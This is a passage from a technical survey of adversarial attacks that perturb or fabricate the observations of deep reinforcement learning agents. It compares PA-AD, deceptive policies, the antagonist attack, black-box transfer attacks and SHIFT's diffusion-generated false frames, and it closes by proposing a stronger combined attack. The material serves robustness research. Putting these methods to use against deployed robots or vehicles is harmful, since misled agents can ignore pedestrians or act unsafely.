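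Here $\Delta$ is the reward the victim earns under the rival attack minus the reward the deceptive policy would earn, and $C$ is the largest average advantage that the attacked victim's actions have over the deceptive policy's in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\Delta = 10$ and $C = 1$, the victim's probabilities would have to match the deceptive policy's to within 0.07%. With $C = 0.1$, a match to within 7% would be enough. A small budget will rarely allow such a close match, so the theorem is of little use for the budgets used against the Pong DQN in the PA-AD tests.

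Two earlier methods also gave the victim a policy to follow. CopyCAT, by Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, lures an agent into following a policy of the attacker's choice. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an attack on one member of a team in the video game StarCraft. A learned policy chooses harmful actions for that member, and a gradient method called d-JSMA alters the member's observations so that it takes those actions. The victim hid until the enemy had nearly beaten its team, then walked towards the enemy and lost too. It occasionally took other actions, but otherwise behaved much as it did when the harmful policy controlled it directly.

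### A plan that the victim can't follow

Ignoring the budget can weaken an attack. Suppose a DQN controls a robot at a junction. Without an attack, the robot goes straight on and earns 10. The left path leads to a ledge, where jumping would earn −10 and stepping back leads to a reward of 8. The right path is a muddy track that ends with a reward of 2. A permitted image can make the robot turn either way. At the ledge, though, the Q-value for jumping is 0.50 below the Q-value for stepping back, and the largest permitted change closes a gap of only 0.14, so the attack can't make the robot jump.

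A planner that assumes full control of the robot predicts a reward of −10 on the left and 2 on the right, so it requests a left turn and then a jump. The robot turns left but steps back from the ledge and earns 8. Replanning doesn't help, because the robot is already at the ledge when the attack fails to make it jump. A director trained with its actor may start with the same requests, but during training the robot earns 8 after going left and 2 after going right, so the director learns to request a right turn.

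The deceptive policy has the value

$$V^-(s) = \min_{a \in A}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^-(s')\Big]$$

Against a deterministic victim, the value $V^*$ under the strongest attack satisfies the same equation, except that the minimum covers only the actions the victim would take in response to some image within the budget.

$V^-$ therefore cannot exceed $V^*$, and the two are equal if the victim can follow a worst possible plan in full. With about four times the budget, the attack could make the robot jump, and both planners would output the same target moves.

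A deceptive policy depends only on the game, so an attacker can train it once and use it against many victims at any budget. A director learns to exploit one victim at one budget, and would need more training to adapt fully to a different victim or budget. If the budget is large enough to make the victim take most of the requested actions, the deceptive policy may be the more practical choice.

### The closest predecessor

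In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sun, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from PA-AD's developers, had already trained a planner with the victim and the image search in the loop. The planner, called the antagonist, is a second agent that receives the true state and chooses whether to attack at that step and which action to aim for. The Carlini-Wagner method makes the image, the victim responds to it, and the antagonist receives the negative of the victim's reward. PPO trains the antagonist on these results. This is very close to PA-AD's procedure for a deterministic victim.

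Unlike the director, the antagonist may attack only a fixed number of steps, but Sun, Zhang and colleagues set no limit on the size of each change. They write that the Carlini-Wagner method can mislead a network on every individual input. If so, the antagonist never has to learn which requests will fail. Limiting the size of each change instead of the number of steps would give almost exactly the PAMDP for a deterministic victim, where the director can leave the victim alone by requesting the action the victim already prefers.

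The limit on steps creates a different difficulty because the antagonist's input doesn't include the number of attacks it has left. The same choice in the same state may therefore work early in the game and do nothing later, once the attacks have run out. Including the count in the input would restore the Markov property.

Choosing the right moments lets an attack do its damage in fewer steps. The antagonist attack of Sun, Zhang and colleagues needed only three steps per life on Pong and Breakout. The strategically timed attack of Lin and colleagues, which acts whenever the victim strongly prefers one action over another, needed six on Pong and five on Breakout. In a car racing simulator, the timed attack needed about 80 steps to do the damage that the critical point attack, also by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, did in one. The timed attack often struck on straight stretches of road, where the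 victim strongly preferred its current steering but a mistake did little harm. The critical point attack predicted where a wrong turn would take the car, so it more often struck at corners.

| Attack | Planner | What it chooses | Image search | Planner trained with the image search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enchanting attack | Search over predicted frames | A sequence of moves | Carlini-Wagner | No |
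| StarCraft attack | Learned policy | An action | d-JSMA | No |
| Antagonist | Learned policy | When to attack, and an action | Carlini-Wagner | Yes, with no size limit |
| Deceptive policy | Learned policy | Action probabilities | FGSM or PGD | No |
| PA-AD | Learned policy | An action or a direction of shift | FGSM or PGD | Yes, within the budget |

Earlier work had therefore already split the attack and trained the planner with the image search in place. PA-AD added a size limit that the planner learns to work within, directions of shift for victims that sample their actions, and a proof that the smaller problem still contains a strongest attack. In their discussion of related work, Sun and colleagues mention the 2017 paper by Lin and colleagues only as an attack on a limited number of steps, so readers could easily miss how similar the designs are.

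Schott and colleagues split the attack differently, with an attacker that learns only the size of each change. It sets the size so that the agent can still earn a share $\alpha$ of the gap between the normal and worst-case rewards. If an agent could earn 10 normally and 0 under the worst attack, $\alpha = 0.3$ would leave it able to earn at least 3. In their example, an agent must cross a narrow bridge. An attack that hides everything at that moment makes the task impossible, so the agent can't learn from it.

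### Attacking without the victim's gradients

PA-AD's actor needs the victim's network. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker without it could compute images on a substitute agent and hope that they also fool the victim, but they didn't test this. Huang and colleagues tried such transfer in 2017 with simple untargeted attacks. Their attacker could train its own agents in the same game, but didn't know the victim's random starting weights or, in some tests, its training algorithm. Yu and Sun report in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these attacks did less damage when the substitute's algorithm differed from the victim's.

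Transfer between robot policies is also uneven. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tests policies that learned by imitating demonstrations, using a single perturbation for all of a policy's inputs. On the Can task, a perturbation computed on a diffusion policy cut a plain imitation policy's success rate to 1%, compared with 72% under random noise. The reverse attack cut the diffusion policy's success rate to 31%, compared with 99% under noise. On Square, the first attack cut success to 4%, compared with 64%, but the reverse attack only cut it to 93%, compared with 96%. On Lift, the diffusion policy's perturbation hardly affected either policy. An attacker who can't test the victim would have trouble predicting these differences.

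The linear example shows roughly how much a poor substitute weakens an attack. Suppose all inputs have equal weight and the substitute's gradient has the right sign for 60% of them. The 40% that are wrong cancel two thirds of the effect of the rest, which leaves a fifth of the maximum shift. The attacker would need five times the budget for the same effect, or 0.001 instead of 0.0002 against the Pong DQN. A poor substitute may weaken PA-AD more than it weakens an untargeted attack, because PA-AD has to cause one particular action rather than any mistake.

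The director could make up for some of the loss. It learns from states and rewards, so it could train against the real victim while the actor used the substitute's gradients. It would then learn which requests also work on the victim. This would require many games with the victim, but no access to its network.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* describes an attack that needs neither gradients nor trial games with the victim. The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, 6,000 steps in all, and a matching environment in which to train its own agent. From these it builds a substitute policy $\pi_s$, a model $f$ that predicts the next observation, and a score $\hat{c}$ that is high for observations unlike those in the safe recordings. At each step it looks for the perturbation that maximises

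$$\hat{c}\big(f(o_t,\, \pi_s(o_t + \delta))\big)$$

The prediction model receives the true observation $o_t$, because the perturbation can affect the world only through the action, as in PA-AD.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks with three budgets each. In 12 of the 15 cases, the attack caused more safety violations than every rival with the same access. In seven of those 12, it also beat attacks that could use the victim's own estimates of reward and safety cost. However, the attack looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't replace the director. The victims received sensor readings instead of images, and the attacker measured success by unsafe behaviour, not lost reward. It is unclear whether 20 recordings would be enough to train a useful substitute for an Atari agent.

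Yu and Sun's attack doesn't use substitutes. Their attacker learns by reinforcement learning, as SA-RL does, but chooses a compact set of image features instead of pixels. A generator network turns these features into a frame, and a second network learns to distinguish such frames from real ones, which pushes the generator towards natural-looking images. The attacker has to query the victim for the action it ranks lowest in each state, but doesn't need the victim's gradients. The method penalises large changes without setting a firm limit, so it can't guarantee that a frame stays within a budget like PA-AD's.

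### Changing what the image shows

Sun, Liu and colleagues developed SHIFT in 2025, an attack that has no budget and changes what the image shows. They train a diffusion model on normal play to generate a plausible next frame from the preceding ones. During the attack, they steer the model towards frames that make the victim choose an action with a low Q-value, while a separate network checks that each frame looks realistic.

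SHIFT has two versions. One alters a detail of what really happened, for example by removing pedestrians and bicycles from a crossing. The other shows the victim a consistent but imaginary sequence, such as one in which the car has already passed the crossing. Both can lead the car to drive on when it should brake. An earlier attack without a budget rotated or shifted the whole image, but Sun, Liu and colleagues found that people could notice the change or denoising defences could undo it.

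SHIFT reportedly lowers rewards by more than half in various environments and breaks the defences tested, including types reported to withstand PA-AD. The comparison is unequal because only PA-AD has a limit on how much it can change the image. The result does show that robustness to small changes doesn't protect an agent from a convincing false image. If an attack removes the pedestrians from a road scene, the agent may respond sensibly to the empty road it sees, and training it to ignore small perturbations won't help it detect that they are missing.

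SHIFT can use the same diffusion model against several victims, but it still needs the victim's policy and Q-values during the attack. Its planning is simpler than PA-AD's. It lowers $Q^\pi(s, \pi(\tilde{s}))$, the victim's own estimate at the true state. MinQ has essentially the same goal, so SHIFT can make the same mistake at the fork.

A director could instead choose the action and have the diffusion model generate a realistic frame that makes the victim take it. The attacker could then induce far more actions than under a small perturbation budget, because it could show the victim a different situation in which the victim would normally take the chosen action. But each false frame has to be consistent with the ones before it, so the director would need to know what the victim had already seen as well as the true state of the game.
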